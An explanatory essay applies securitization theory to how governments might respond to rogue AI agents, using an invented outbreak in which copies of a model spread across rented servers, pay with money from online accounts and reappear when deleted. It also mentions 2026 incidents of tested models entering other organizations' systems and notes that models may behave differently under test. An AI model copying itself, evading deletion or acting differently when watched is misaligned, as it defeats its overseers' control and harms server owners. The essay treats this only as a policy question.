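# Securitization theory and the political response to rogue AI agents

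## What securitization theory says

If rogue AI agents began to spread from computer to computer, who would take charge of stopping them, and could the public see what the responders did? A rogue AI agent is an AI system that takes actions its developer or operator did not authorize and does not control. In an outbreak, such agents would persist or spread on computers outside their developer's control, for instance by copying themselves onto rented or hacked servers faster than anyone could find and wipe them. Nobody has recorded a lasting outbreak, but AI models under test entered other organizations' systems in incidents that came to light in July and August 2026.

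If an AI agent went rogue, a regulator could order the developer to withdraw the model, police could look for whoever released it, or a military command or intelligence agency could secretly attack the servers. The choice would depend partly on technical facts, since a withdrawal order does little against software that its developer no longer controls. But officials would also have to say what kind of problem they faced, and other people would have to believe them. Securitization theory deals with how an issue comes to count as a threat to survival, and with what a government may then do that it could not do before.

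Scholars at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, known as the Copenhagen School, developed securitization theory in the last years of the Cold War and the decade that followed. Ole Wæver set it out early on in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), which is still often quoted. He then wrote the standard book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde. The theory is much more widely read in Europe than in the United States. In their textbook chapter *Securitization Theory*, Baele and Thomson count over seventy articles about it since 1995 in the European journal *Security Dialogue*, and none in the American journal *International Security*.

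### Security as a speech act

During the 1980s, many scholars wanted to broaden the idea of security beyond armies to include poverty, migration and the environment. Wæver thought they assumed that security exists as a condition in the world before anyone talks about it and that more of it is always better. He rejected both assumptions and argued that the word's history centres on defence and the state. When someone calls pollution a security problem, listeners will picture a threat and a state organizing a defence against it, whether or not that picture suits pollution.

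Securitization theory models security on war. Wæver took from the Prussian theorist Clausewitz the idea of war as a test of wills with no built-in limit. A state that loses can no longer decide other matters for itself, so winning takes priority over them. An economic or political danger can have the same structure if it could end a state's capacity to govern itself. On this account, a security problem is one that someone presents as taking priority over all other questions, because a community that failed to deal with it could no longer decide those questions for itself.

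Wæver next drew on the philosophy of language. J. L. Austin had pointed out that some sentences perform an action instead of describing one. For example, a person who says "I do" at a wedding is getting married, and a person who says "I name this ship" is naming it. Austin distinguished between what the words say, what the speaker does in saying them (warn, promise, command) and what effect they have on those who hear them. We judge a promise by whether the speaker was in a position to make it and whether the act succeeded, since it makes little sense to ask whether a promise is true.

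Wæver argued that by calling a development a security issue, a representative of the state moves it into a different category and claims a "special right" to use whatever means will block it. Something is a security problem, he wrote, "when the elites declare it to be so". He recognized that this is convenient for the elites, because a government can change the rules when someone tries to force unwanted change on it. He did not think there was any easy way to stop officials from using that power for their own ends.

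Securitization theory leaves open whether a given danger is real and is concerned with what happens once somebody with authority calls it a threat. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short introduction to the Copenhagen School, compares road accidents with terrorism. Accidents kill far more people each year, yet societies accept them as a given, while governments since September 2001 have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and years of war. Nobody could have predicted from the death tolls which of the two would be treated this way. By the same reasoning, a dangerous AI outbreak could be treated as a technical nuisance, and a fairly harmless one could set off a national emergency.

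### From ignored to exceptional

The 1998 book places every issue on a scale from non-politicized to securitized. Governments do not handle non-politicized issues, and the public does not argue about them. Politicized issues are in the middle and belong to public policy. Legislatures pass laws on them, agencies spend money on them, and newspapers complain about them. Securitized issues are those that people have accepted as threats to survival and for which they allow the government to break the normal rules. Issues can move in both directions, and desecuritization is the move from security handling back to ordinary politics.

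Securitization theory separates ordinary politics from exceptional measures by whether a response follows normal procedures, not by how strict it is. A regulator with power to inspect AI companies, fine them and close their data centres would still be part of ordinary politics, provided that a legislature had passed the law in public and a court could hear appeals. Exceptional measures include secrecy where the government would normally have to publish, emergency powers, and decisions that bypass the legislature or the courts. Even a mild response can be exceptional, such as a quiet, unlawful phone call asking a hosting company to switch off some servers.

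### Speakers, referent objects and audiences

Securitizing an issue requires several parties. The securitizing actor is whoever declares the threat, usually a political leader or a ministry. The 1998 book also allows for lobbyists and pressure groups, so an AI company or a group of worried researchers could fill the role. The referent object is what the actor says is in danger and has a right to survive. It is often the state, but it can also be a nation's identity, an economy, an ecosystem or a species.

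The speaker also needs an audience to accept the claim. Until it does, the speaker has made only a securitizing move. The securitization is complete when the audience agrees both that the threat is one of survival and that it warrants the exceptional measures. Wæver's 1995 chapter puts more weight on the speaker, as if speaking were almost enough to securitize an issue, and *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) points out that both ideas appear on a single page of the 1998 book. This is one of several criticisms that later writers have made. The version with an audience is much more useful for studying an actual government, because researchers can see when a securitization fails, such as when the legislature votes the measure down or the court strikes it out.

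The audience does not have to be the public. Critical Legal Thinking lists fellow members of the political, economic or military elite as possible audiences, and for secret measures they may be the only ones. A minister who persuades six colleagues has completed a securitization in the theory's sense, even if nobody else hears the argument.

What makes acceptance more likely? The Copenhagen authors name three "facilitating conditions", which Stritzel reproduces:

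- The speaker follows the grammar of security, with talk of survival, urgency and priority over other business.
- The speaker holds a position of authority in the eyes of the audience.
- The alleged threat has features that help the claim along. Tanks massed on a border make talk of invasion easier to believe.

An AI outbreak would meet some of the theory's conditions for successful securitization better than others. It fits the grammar of security easily, since software copies itself fast and a warning that tomorrow will be too late sounds plausible. The speakers' authority is less certain, because the people who best understand the agents might work for the company that built them, which gives listeners a reason to discount what they say. The public also can't see copies of a program on rented servers, so the audience has to take the danger on trust unless the agents have already broken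 something that people use.

Baele and Thomson identify each part of securitization in the response to the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020 Emmanuel Macron told the French that they were "at war", and Boris Johnson and Donald Trump spoke in similar terms. The leaders were the securitizing actors, their citizens were the audience, and the virus was the threat. The referent objects were the nation, its welfare state and the lives of individuals. Lockdowns and curfews followed. Securitization was neither automatic nor universal, since critics in several countries demanded more parliamentary scrutiny and Sweden's government largely avoided the language of war.

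Martial language, a broken rule and a larger role for the military can each occur without the others. In the American case, Trump talked of Pearl Harbor, but his order of 2 April 2020 on the production of medical supplies gave the coordinating role to the secretaries of health and of homeland security. In his September 2014 speech on Ebola, by contrast, Barack Obama called the epidemic a potential threat to global security, put an army general in command of a new centre in Liberia to support the civilian effort, and said that no organization on Earth was better at such work than the American armed forces. Baele and Thomson treat the speech as a clear case of securitization. That may be too quick, since it is hard to say which normal rule Obama broke by sending soldiers to help with logistics.

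### Why Wæver wanted less security

Wæver formed his view while watching Eastern Europe. During the Cold War, the communist governments there treated nearly all contact between their societies and the West as a danger to the system, and they could invoke "security" to block it by any means they had. Western politicians who wanted change therefore had to press for it without frightening the regimes into an emergency response. West Germany's Willy Brandt spoke of stabilizing the status quo in order to overcome it, because without a threat the rulers would lose their excuse. Wæver summed up the programme as "less security, more politics!" Its aim, in a phrase he borrowed from his colleague Egbert Jahn, was to turn threats into challenges that ordinary politics could handle.

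In 1989 the elites of Eastern Europe's communist regimes stopped believing in the system, and when the crisis came nobody wanted to call for order. Wæver read this as a speech act that failed. He thought security claims get some of their force from the possibility of failure, because a government that declares an emergency risks losing more than the argument over the issue at hand. He added in a note that small states often avoid calling something a security problem when they can do nothing about it, as Finland did with the Soviet Union. A government that could not remove rogue agents from its networks would have the same reason not to call them a security problem.

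His other long example is the environment, and it bears more directly on AI. By the early 1990s activists and some security officials were speaking of "environmental security", hoping that the label would bring money and urgency. Wæver collected the objections:

- Security is about contests between wills, and nobody pollutes a river in order to defeat a state.
- The label calls up a centralized state response. Richard Moss, whom Wæver quotes, observed that when the danger is organized violence, a state empowers its military and intelligence institutions, and he warned that this instinct suits environmental problems badly.
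- It encourages people to sort the world into "us" and "them", and so to overlook their own part in causing the trouble.
- It defends whatever exists, including things that may not deserve it.

Moss doubted that either soldiers or centralized regulatory agencies would manage global environmental problems well, though he is sometimes read as arguing for civilian regulators in place of soldiers. Buzan preferred to treat the environment as part of the economy and make producers and consumers count the damage in their costs. The rough equivalent for AI would be making developers pay for the damage their models cause.

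The objection about wills is weaker for rogue AI agents. An agent that copies itself and works around attempts to delete it behaves much more like an opponent than a polluted river does, even if nobody can say whether it wants anything, so people will easily talk about it in terms of attack and defence. The objection about "us" and "them" seems, if anything, stronger. If an official says that a foreign state is behind an outbreak, few people will go on asking why a domestic company built a model that could escape.

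The general case against securitization is that it limits debate, concentrates power in a few hands, and excuses those who hold it from explaining themselves. It can also worsen relations between states. When one state arms itself out of fear, others cannot tell whether it means to defend or attack, so they arm too and everyone ends up less safe. Scholars call this the security dilemma. For these reasons the 1998 book calls desecuritization the "optimal long range option". Wæver also preferred desecuritization, but at the end of his 1995 chapter he allowed that securitization may at times seem necessary. His example was Europe after the Cold War, where presenting fragmentation as a threat might help prevent a return to rivalry and war. A serious AI outbreak would be a natural candidate for another exception, though whether it should be one is the hardest question in the subject.

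### When the threat is to everyone

Most of the theory's cases involve states, or groups of similar size, that define one another as friends or enemies. Buzan and Wæver had argued that securitization happens mainly at this middle level, partly because it is hard to find audiences for claims made on behalf of a single person or the whole international system. Their article *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) examines the levels between the middle and the whole system. It uses the term macrosecuritization for securitization on a scale above the single state, which in the largest case has all humanity as its referent object.

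A macrosecuritization can combine many smaller ones. Romaniuk and Webb (2015), in *Extraordinary Measures*, describe the American "war on terror" as a large number of low-level and niche securitizations that together produced a single monolithic threat. The United States used drones for targeted killing far more often after declaring that war. In an AI outbreak, separate alarms about hospitals, banks and power stations could likewise merge into one.

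Claims about humanity are already part of the politics of AI. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of AI companies to discuss existential risks, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The political scientist Nathan Sears had proposed in 2020 that governments adopt "existential security" as a goal. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) are sympathetic to his idea but wary of it. They argue that because no institution speaks for humanity, somebody has to decide who belongs to it and what would save it, and a powerful state will probably do so. They fear that a global security elite will repeat national security practice at the global level, within the existing hierarchy of states.

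Their worry is fair, since a claim on behalf of humanity may be a cover for one country's interests. But it may also be the only claim that gives rival governments a reason to work together against software that crosses borders. Which one it is depends on whether anyone outside the speaker's country accepts it.

### One announcement, several responses

An invented case, in which the facts stay the same throughout, shows how much can depend on how an event is described. A country has a civilian AI regulator, a national police force and a military cyber command. One Monday an official announces that copies of a commercial AI model are running on some 4,000 servers in eleven countries. Nobody at the developer started them. The copies pay for the servers with money from online accounts, and when an owner deletes one, another appears elsewhere.

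Suppose the official is the head of the regulator, who says that the model is a defective product, that the developer is at fault, and that customers and server owners could lose money and data. The regulator orders the developer to withdraw the model, publish a tool for detecting copies and pay for the clean-up. The order is public, the developer may appeal, and citizens can follow almost all of the process. No one has claimed that survival is at stake, and the regulator has followed the normal rules, so the issue is politicized but not securitized. However, the order binds the developer, who does not control the copies.

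If a prosecutor makes the announcement instead, she says that somebody has broken the law, perhaps by stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and running copies. The threat is then to property and the rule of law. Police get warrants from a judge, seize the servers they can reach and ask foreign forces for help with the rest. The inquiry is secret for a while, but if it leads to a trial, a defence lawyer will challenge the evidence in open court. This is still ordinary politics. It also depends on there being a culprit, and if nobody decided to release the agents, the police may have no one to charge.

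In another version, the defence minister says the copies could shut down the electricity grid and leave the state unable to govern, and that there are only days to act. He has named the state as the referent object and claimed both urgency and priority, which makes this a securitizing move. In a closed session, he asks the leaders of the legislature to let the cyber command break into the servers and wipe them, including those abroad, without warrants and without telling the owners. If they agree, the securitization is complete, and the public may not learn what the command did until years later, if ever. If they tell him to go back to the regulator and the courts, the move has failed, and the next one will be harder to make.

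The minister also chooses whom to name as the enemy, and this matters as much as the choice of referent object. If he names the AI itself, the task is to find and remove its copies. If he says that a foreign state released them, he is asking for something closer to retaliation, and the developer becomes a victim and a national asset to protect. If he blames the developer, he could use the same emergency to justify taking over its offices and computers. He might also tell the United Nations that all humanity is at risk. His audience would then be other governments, some of which would suspect a pretext for breaking into servers on their soil.

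The example is simplified. Real officials describe the problem in several of these ways in one press conference, and agencies compete for the job. Events also affect which descriptions people accept. After an actual blackout, the regulator's talk of a defective product would persuade few people. The theory also tends to leave out a rival explanation: the cyber command may get the work because it is the only body with people who can do it, whatever anybody says in public. Wæver conceded part of this when he wrote that the speech act is more than a word, since the speaker must also have the means to block the threat. Determining whether authority moved because of a claim or a capability requires evidence about timing and available skills.

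### Six questions for every case

An introductory text from E-International Relations, an online publisher, summarizes the theory as three questions: who security is for, what it protects them from, and who provides it. Analyzing disputes over AI requires a somewhat longer list, because people disagree about the source of the danger and because the analysis must explain how work is divided between civilian and military agencies.

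1. Who speaks? A minister, a company executive and a researcher can say the same sentence with very different force. It also matters what the speaker stands to gain if people believe it.

2. What is under threat? Only a claim about the survival of something, such as a state or humanity, makes a securitizing move. A warning that customers may lose data does not, however loudly someone delivers it.

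3. Is the named threat the AI itself, a foreign state or a company? Each answer points to a different target for the response, and speakers often slide from one to another.

4. Who accepts the claim? Votes, budgets, court rulings and the conduct of allied governments are better evidence than applause. Where the audience is a closed committee, acceptance may leave no public trace for a long time.

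5. Which normal rule does the response break? If there is no answer, the issue has stayed within ordinary politics, even if officials have talked of war. Secrecy counts as an answer where the law or settled practice would otherwise require publication.

6. Which agency gains authority? The signs to look for are new legal powers, money, staff and access to AI models, along with any agency that lost them. A defence or intelligence body can gain all of these with no emergency speech at all, simply because it was asked to help and then stayed.

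## Revisions of the theory and its first applications to AI

The 1998 book made the audience's consent decisive but defined the audience only as "those the securitizing act attempts to convince". In 2005 the political scientist Thierry Balzacq tried to explain why an audience consents. He argued that a speaker has to identify with the listeners' feelings, needs and interests and fit the language to their experience. He also argued that success depends a good deal on the circumstances, so a warning that follows the grammar of security perfectly can still fail if it comes at the wrong time.

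If Balzacq is right, people would react differently to the same sentence about rogue agents before and after a blackout. A defence committee that has spent years worrying about China would more readily believe in a foreign culprit than in a faulty product. Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, draw on his argument but add that speakers help create their audience when they say who "we" are and what we stand to lose. Appeals to context can also become circular, since anyone can say after a successful move that the mood was right. To avoid this, researchers would have to name the audience and its interests before they know the outcome. Wertman and Kaunert (2022) put the audience first among the parts of the theory that still need development.

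### Security without a speech

Balzacq later joined Didier Bigo and three others in a more radical criticism. Bigo is the best-known member of the Paris School, which studies security through the daily work of security professionals. In *Security Practices*, Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues (2010) object that the Copenhagen School concentrates on what politicians say and neglects the routines, technology and know-how that give their words effect. Officials often introduce security measures as part of normal business, without any talk of emergency.

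The Paris School borrows the idea of a "field" from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. In this field, police, soldiers, customs officers, intelligence analysts and the companies that work for them compete for missions, money and the authority to say what is dangerous. They also bring habits from earlier work. An analyst who has hunted foreign spies for twenty years will probably suspect one behind an odd server log, even without any plan to enlarge the agency.

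Balzacq and colleagues illustrate this with the old division between police, who kept order at home, and armies, which fought abroad. The division was never complete, and it has weakened since the 1970s as police forces worked together across borders and soldiers took on counterterrorism at home. They attribute the change less to new kinds of violence than to struggles between agencies. They also doubt that a government can call in the army for an emergency and afterwards restore the earlier division of roles, because relations between the security professions will have changed in the meantime.

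The two schools differ on when authority would shift in response to rogue AI. On the Copenhagen account, it shifts after someone claims, publicly or privately, that survival is at stake. On the Paris account, it may shift earlier and with no clear date, as an intelligence agency lends staff to a civilian testing unit, briefs companies in secret and supplies the monitoring tools that everyone comes to depend on. The agencies' existing habits would also affect whom they watch. In a later article in *Foucault Studies*, Bigo argues that policies of fear produce lists of "persons of interest" instead of indicators of dangerous change. After an outbreak, agencies built to watch people might well watch engineers and users more closely than software.

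Not everyone accepts such a sharp distinction between words and routines. In their 2009 article, Hansen and Nissenbaum had already sided with Iver Neumann, who held that practices can't be separated from language, since some of them involve speech acts and nobody can think about the rest outside discourse. A more practical difficulty is that if routine monitoring counts as securitization, so does nearly everything a security agency does. The Paris School's approach is useful for finding slow transfers of authority but offers no obvious threshold for distinguishing a takeover from ordinary help.

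### Threats and risks

Other writers had begun to say that risk was the new security, with governments making exceptional measures permanent and aiming them at hypothetical dangers. Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012) argued for distinguishing the two. Securitization concerns a threat that will directly cause harm, while riskification concerns the conditions that make harm possible and calls for precaution and long-term management.

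His case was climate change, which had puzzled the Copenhagen School. Politicians had spoken of it as a security issue for years, yet Oels (2012) reports no evidence that governments had adopted extraordinary measures or undemocratic procedures in response. By the Copenhagen test, the securitization of climate change had failed. With the concept of riskification, the same response can be interpreted as governments taking the danger seriously and managing it with targets and safety margins.

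*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) compares threat, risk and ordinary politics using a scheme adapted from Mark Rhinard and colleagues. The last row below applies this scheme to rogue agents.

| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speakers describe | Direct harm to something whose survival is at stake | Conditions that could lead to harm | A matter people can measure and adjust |
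| What they ask for | Defence | Better governance and resilience | The best trade-off with other goods |
| What this justifies | Secrecy and unconstrained action | Precaution and safety margins | Compromise |
| Response to rogue agents | Break into servers and wipe the copies | Test models before release and limit what they can reach | Weigh the cost of testing against cheaper products |

Before an outbreak, people can talk about rogue agents almost only in terms of risk. Once copies are running, the language of threat becomes much easier to use, and a government that has put off precautions may find that only the first column still looks adequate. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also observe that risk management tends to grow where administrative bodies and regulatory instruments already exist. A country with no AI regulator would have little to build on.

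Risk language can also be dangerous. The threat from a rogue agent ends when its last copy is gone, but the conditions that make an outbreak possible will last as long as people build capable models, so precautions against them could last just as long. Hobson and Corry point to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they read as leading to surveillance of the whole planet because someone might develop a devastating technology. Precaution on that scale would be far more intrusive than a short emergency.

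### When securitizing would be justified

Wæver allowed that securitization may sometimes be necessary but gave no test for such cases. Rita Floyd, of the University of Birmingham, has tried to supply one. Her Just Securitization Theory adapts the philosophy of just war, which sets out when a state may start a war and how it may fight. Floyd (2019), in *Just Initiation of Securitization*, and related work, gives these conditions for starting:

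1. There is an existential threat as a matter of fact, whether or not anyone has noticed it.
2. The thing under threat deserves protection because it meets basic human needs.
3. The securitizing actor sincerely intends to deal with that threat.
4. Securitization will not cause more harm than it seeks to prevent.
5. It has a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

In *Just Conduct in Securitization*, Floyd sets further conditions for carrying out securitization. The measures must fit the threat and must not be used against some other issue. Those who carry them out should choose the least harmful measure that works and respect certain human rights. They must stop once the threat has gone.

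In the previous section's hypothetical outbreak, the defence minister wants the cyber command to wipe the copies. Renting servers with other people's money is a crime, but it doesn't threaten anyone's survival, so on those facts the minister's case fails the first condition. It might meet that condition if the copies had entered the systems that control the electricity grid. In her thesis, *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, Nathalie Rataj (2022) criticizes the theory on this point. Identifying a real existential threat requires judging capabilities and intentions, and she draws on research about the security dilemma to show how uncertain both are.

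Capabilities may be somewhat easier to judge for an AI agent than for a foreign army. The developer probably still has the same model and can let testers run it, although the escaped copies may have acquired new tools, and a model may behave differently under test. Intentions are harder to judge, but Floyd's theory doesn't require them. In E-International Relations' *Interview* she says that responses to Covid-19 show that full securitization isn't reserved for threats that somebody intends. She also distinguishes full securitization from "rhetorical" securitization, in which the audience consents but nobody's behaviour changes. A minister who won approval for a strike that the cyber command never carried out would have achieved only rhetorical securitization.

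The second condition covers hospital patients who depend on the grid, but not the developer's lead over its competitors. The third disqualifies a minister who wants the emergency to get permanent access to the company's models, no matter how real the threat is. Wiping rented servers could also cause serious harm, because it could destroy other customers' data and foreign governments might mistake the intrusion for an attack.

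The fifth condition may be the hardest to meet. The command has to find nearly every copy, because a few copies that survive could restart the outbreak after the operation has already done its harm. Hosting companies might do as well by closing accounts and cutting off the agents' money. Floyd's conditions would therefore probably forbid the minister's plan on Monday, but might permit it on Friday if substations had started to fail and the hosting companies had achieved nothing.

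Floyd argues in *When is securitization morally required* that permissible securitization becomes obligatory only when it is also a last resort. That condition is hard to apply to an outbreak of rogue AI, because each day spent on gentler measures gives the software more time to copy itself. Ending the emergency is also hard. Nobody can prove that the last copy is gone, so an agency that likes its new powers will have a respectable reason to keep them.

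Rataj would rather have researchers study how speakers and audiences argue about morality than judge whether a threat is real. That is reasonable advice for a historian, but an official who has to vote on the minister's request needs some view of the facts, however uncertain. Floyd at least specifies which facts to ask for.

### What carries over from cybersecurity

The Copenhagen School did not expect computers to matter much. Its 1998 book mentions the Pentagon's warnings about hacking as an attempted securitization with "no cascading effects on other security issues". By the time Hansen and Nissenbaum wrote, the United States had a national strategy for cyberspace and NATO had backed a cyber defence centre in Estonia. The two scholars argue that cybersecurity has become a sector of its own, distinguished by a combination of three features.

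Hypersecuritization presents many disasters as following from one another almost at once. Buzan had used the word for exaggerated threats and excessive countermeasures, but Hansen and Nissenbaum drop exaggeration from the definition because calling a threat exaggerated assumes that someone knows its true size. In a 1996 exercise, the research institute RAND imagined banks being looted, planes and trains crashing, and airbases losing power. Nothing like this had happened, so people who warned of cyber disaster compared it to Pearl Harbor, whereas nuclear strategists could point to Hiroshima itself. Sceptics could therefore call the warnings overblown, but nobody could show that the disaster was impossible. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* describes such scenarios as a key rhetorical tactic that advocates of cybersecurity kept using even though perceptions of the threat remained ambiguous.

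Everyday security practices connect these scenarios to people's own experience. Someone who has lost money to credit card fraud finds it easier to believe that Russians could loot a bank. The same person also becomes responsible for everyone else's safety, because attackers can use a carelessly protected computer without its owner noticing. FBI officials even suggested that computer owners should need a licence, as drivers do.

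Hansen and Nissenbaum call the third feature technification, in which speakers present an issue as one that only technical experts can resolve, and therefore as politically neutral. Computer scientists can then act as securitizing actors while appearing apolitical. Unlike desecuritization, which opens an issue to public argument, technification closes it off. The two are easy to confuse because both make an issue look calmer.

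They test the scheme on Estonia. In April and May 2007, after the government decided to move a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, attackers overwhelmed the websites of the president, parliament, news media and two largest banks. The *New York Times* called it the first real war in cyberspace. Estonian ministers wanted their NATO allies to treat it as an attack on the country's sovereignty, which would have brought in the alliance's mutual defence clause, but the allies refused. The ministers could not trace the attacks to the Russian state, and the attackers had not touched the systems that run electricity or traffic. As the *Daily Mail* put it, "in Estonia no one died". Over the following year, however, NATO adopted a cyber defence policy, set up an authority to manage it and began to concern itself with its members' open networks as well as its own encrypted ones, which gave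 the alliance a lasting role in protecting civilian systems.

Much of this also applies to AI agents. The disaster scenarios involve the same speed and chain of consequences, and copies of an agent on rented servers would be as hard to trace as the hijacked computers that attacked Estonia from some fifty countries. Hansen and Nissenbaum also cite computer scientists who warned in the 1990s that computer systems could be dangerous even without an attacker, because they are unpredictable. The lack of precedent is a weaker objection since the break-outs of 2026, though these were small compared with any disaster scenario.

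Everyday responsibility carries over less well to AI. Computer owners can install security updates, but hardly anyone outside a few companies can change how a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) behaves. Developers are therefore a more natural target than the public, and regulating them is more practical than regulating millions of careless computer owners was. People who run agents on their own machines are the exception.

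The authority of experts is the least certain of the three. Hansen and Nissenbaum contrast computer experts, whom the public tended to see as neutral, with environmental scientists, whose evidence opponents had contested so often that some of the scientists looked like political actors. AI researchers resemble the environmental scientists, because they disagree openly about whether AI could end humanity and many work for companies with much to gain or lose. But governments can't examine the most capable models without the developers' help, so developers control access to what they study in a way climate scientists never did.

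### The first studies of AI

In 2021, Jinghan Zeng published an article on the securitization of AI in China. For the United States, the fullest study is by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells. They collected twenty-five texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organizations, and the press, tagged passages with thirty labels, and counted how often the labels appeared, alone and together. "Risk" appeared 1,135 times and "threat" 383 times.

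Official texts differed sharply. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, regulation accounted for 20.3 per cent of all labels and militarization for 1.6 per cent. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, regulation accounted for 3.3 per cent and militarization for 10.7 per cent, and the commission mentioned China 696 times. Scientists' statements more often named humanity as the referent object. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read most of these statements as macrosecuritization, some in the language of risk and some in the language of threat.

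The counts are good evidence that American institutions describe AI differently, but weaker evidence of why, since a commission on national security will naturally write about armed forces. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that the party in power may also matter, but admit they can't settle this. Some of their labels are debatable. For example, they class the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as threat-based, although it uses the word "risk", names no enemy and proposes no exceptional measure. More importantly, they studied speakers, not audiences, so the counts don't show whether Congress or the courts accepted a claim, or which agency gained from it.

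Their policy argument is more useful than their counts for thinking about an outbreak. They think national securitization can sometimes protect everyone. For example, if Washington makes companies guard their models against Chinese theft, the models will also be harder for criminals to steal. They list loss of control over advanced AI among the dangers that affect every state, so self-interest alone might lead governments to act against it. But a state that mainly fears its rival's lead may race ahead with less caution, or even attack the rival's data centres. They cite Nathan Sears's finding that great-power rivalry is the main reason past attempts to securitize dangers to humanity have failed.

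Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that governments should manage AI as a risk and gradually move it into ordinary politics. They point out that many proposals need no securitization, citing the requirement in Biden's order that developers report on the training and testing of large models. But the order based that requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about supplying the military, which weakens the example. They also leave open what risk managers should do once precaution has failed and an outbreak has begun.

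Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, asks how commercial AI comes to count as strategic. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match or exceed people across many kinds of work. "Low" AGI is a product that companies sell under public regulation, while "high" AGI is a state's secret instrument for defence and intelligence. Max takes the distinction from a study of European Union–Russia relations, where trade continued through a deep strategic crisis. He argues that engineers who solve practical problems together see each other in concrete terms, while distant leaders think of adversaries in the abstract. Cooperation therefore rarely spreads up to the leaders, but they can impose conflict from above, for instance with export controls.

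Max treats the reclassification of commercial AI as a securitizing move that needs an audience. His example is the American effort to present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat, a claim that European companies with good experience of the equipment may not accept. Max offers definitions and analogies but no data on any reclassification, and he sets no threshold at which a product becomes an instrument of state. An escaped commercial model would be hard to fit into his account, since a company built it for sale but neither a company nor a state still controls it.

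*AI going rogue?* by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) deals in part with how warnings of extinction reach governments. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, frequent comparisons of machines to people, and little attention to infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. They worry that such work lends weight to distant dangers at the expense of present harms. As signs of its influence, they mention that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning to the European Parliament in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on existential risk, later chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Center also helped draft a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests and made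 developers liable for harm.

In the theory's terms, these are all examples of politicization. A legislature passed the bill and the governor vetoed it, and the code of practice came out of public working groups. The risk of extinction is about as strong a claim as anyone can make, and in these cases it led to ordinary regulation or to nothing.

The link from narrative to policy is also the least tested part of the paper. Bareis and colleagues illustrate it with examples in their introduction, but their systematic evidence comes from academic journals, which politicians seldom read. They acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. One example seems mistaken. They credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk into American policymaking, though he has publicly ridiculed the idea. They searched for papers in September 2024, almost two years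 before the break-outs, when officials who heard warnings about rogue AI had no incident to compare them with.

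## Who gained power when atomic energy and HIV/AIDS became security issues

Civilians ended up in charge of both atomic energy after 1945 and HIV/AIDS after 2000, although critics of securitization expect an issue to pass to soldiers and spies once people accept it as a threat to survival. The two cases are good tests of that expectation because laws, budgets and official records show who took over. The civilians in charge of the atomic bomb, however, ran it under a secrecy law that covered a whole field of science.

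### The Army's bill

In the last weeks of the Second World War, War Department lawyers drafted a bill to control atomic energy in peacetime. General Leslie Groves had directed the Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime programme to build the bomb. *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein, 2013) recounts that he assumed Congress would more or less pass what he recommended. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill on 3 October 1945. That month President Truman urged Congress to act quickly. He admitted that restricting scientific communication might seem drastic, but argued that the bomb involved forces of nature "too dangerous to fit into any of our usual concepts". This is close to a textbook securitizing move, since he was asking Congress to set aside a normal rule because of the size of the danger.

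The May-Johnson bill, remembered as the military's bill, also provided for civilian control on paper. It would have created a commission of part-time members, with a full-time administrator and deputy to run it day to day. Serving officers could hold both full-time jobs, and critics suspected that they would. The commission would have owned all the raw materials, plants and technical information, and anyone who disclosed that information would have faced heavy fines and prison. Scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge wrote in a petition, quoted in the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, that the new body would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review", because its own security rules could hide the policies that people might want to criticize.

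May allowed one day of public hearings. Groves testified for the bill, along with Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had managed much of the country's wartime science. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, with some misgivings. But Leo Szilard, Harold Urey and others who had worked on the bomb went to Washington to lobby against the bill. They founded a federation with a small office and one secretary, and won support from the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large trade union federation. May conceded a second day of hearings, and Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of the year.

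Congress always accepted that the bomb was a matter of national survival, but it doubted that the Army should keep control of it. An audience can agree that survival is at stake and still put a different institution in charge.

### A civilian commission that kept military secrets

Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, introduced a rival bill in December 1945. It provided for five full-time civilian commissioners, fairly open research and civilian custody of the weapons. Groves objected to nearly all of this. He thought the security provisions were weak and the military presence was too small. According to Atomic Archive, he also expected part-time posts to attract more eminent people.

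In February 1946 Groves leaked to the press that Igor Gouzenko, a defector from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had exposed a spy ring in Canada. Wellerstein says that Groves was not very worried about the ring, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he thought important. But the news badly damaged the campaign against secrecy. Groves would fail Floyd's test of sincerity, but his move worked better than Truman's, perhaps because it named an enemy.

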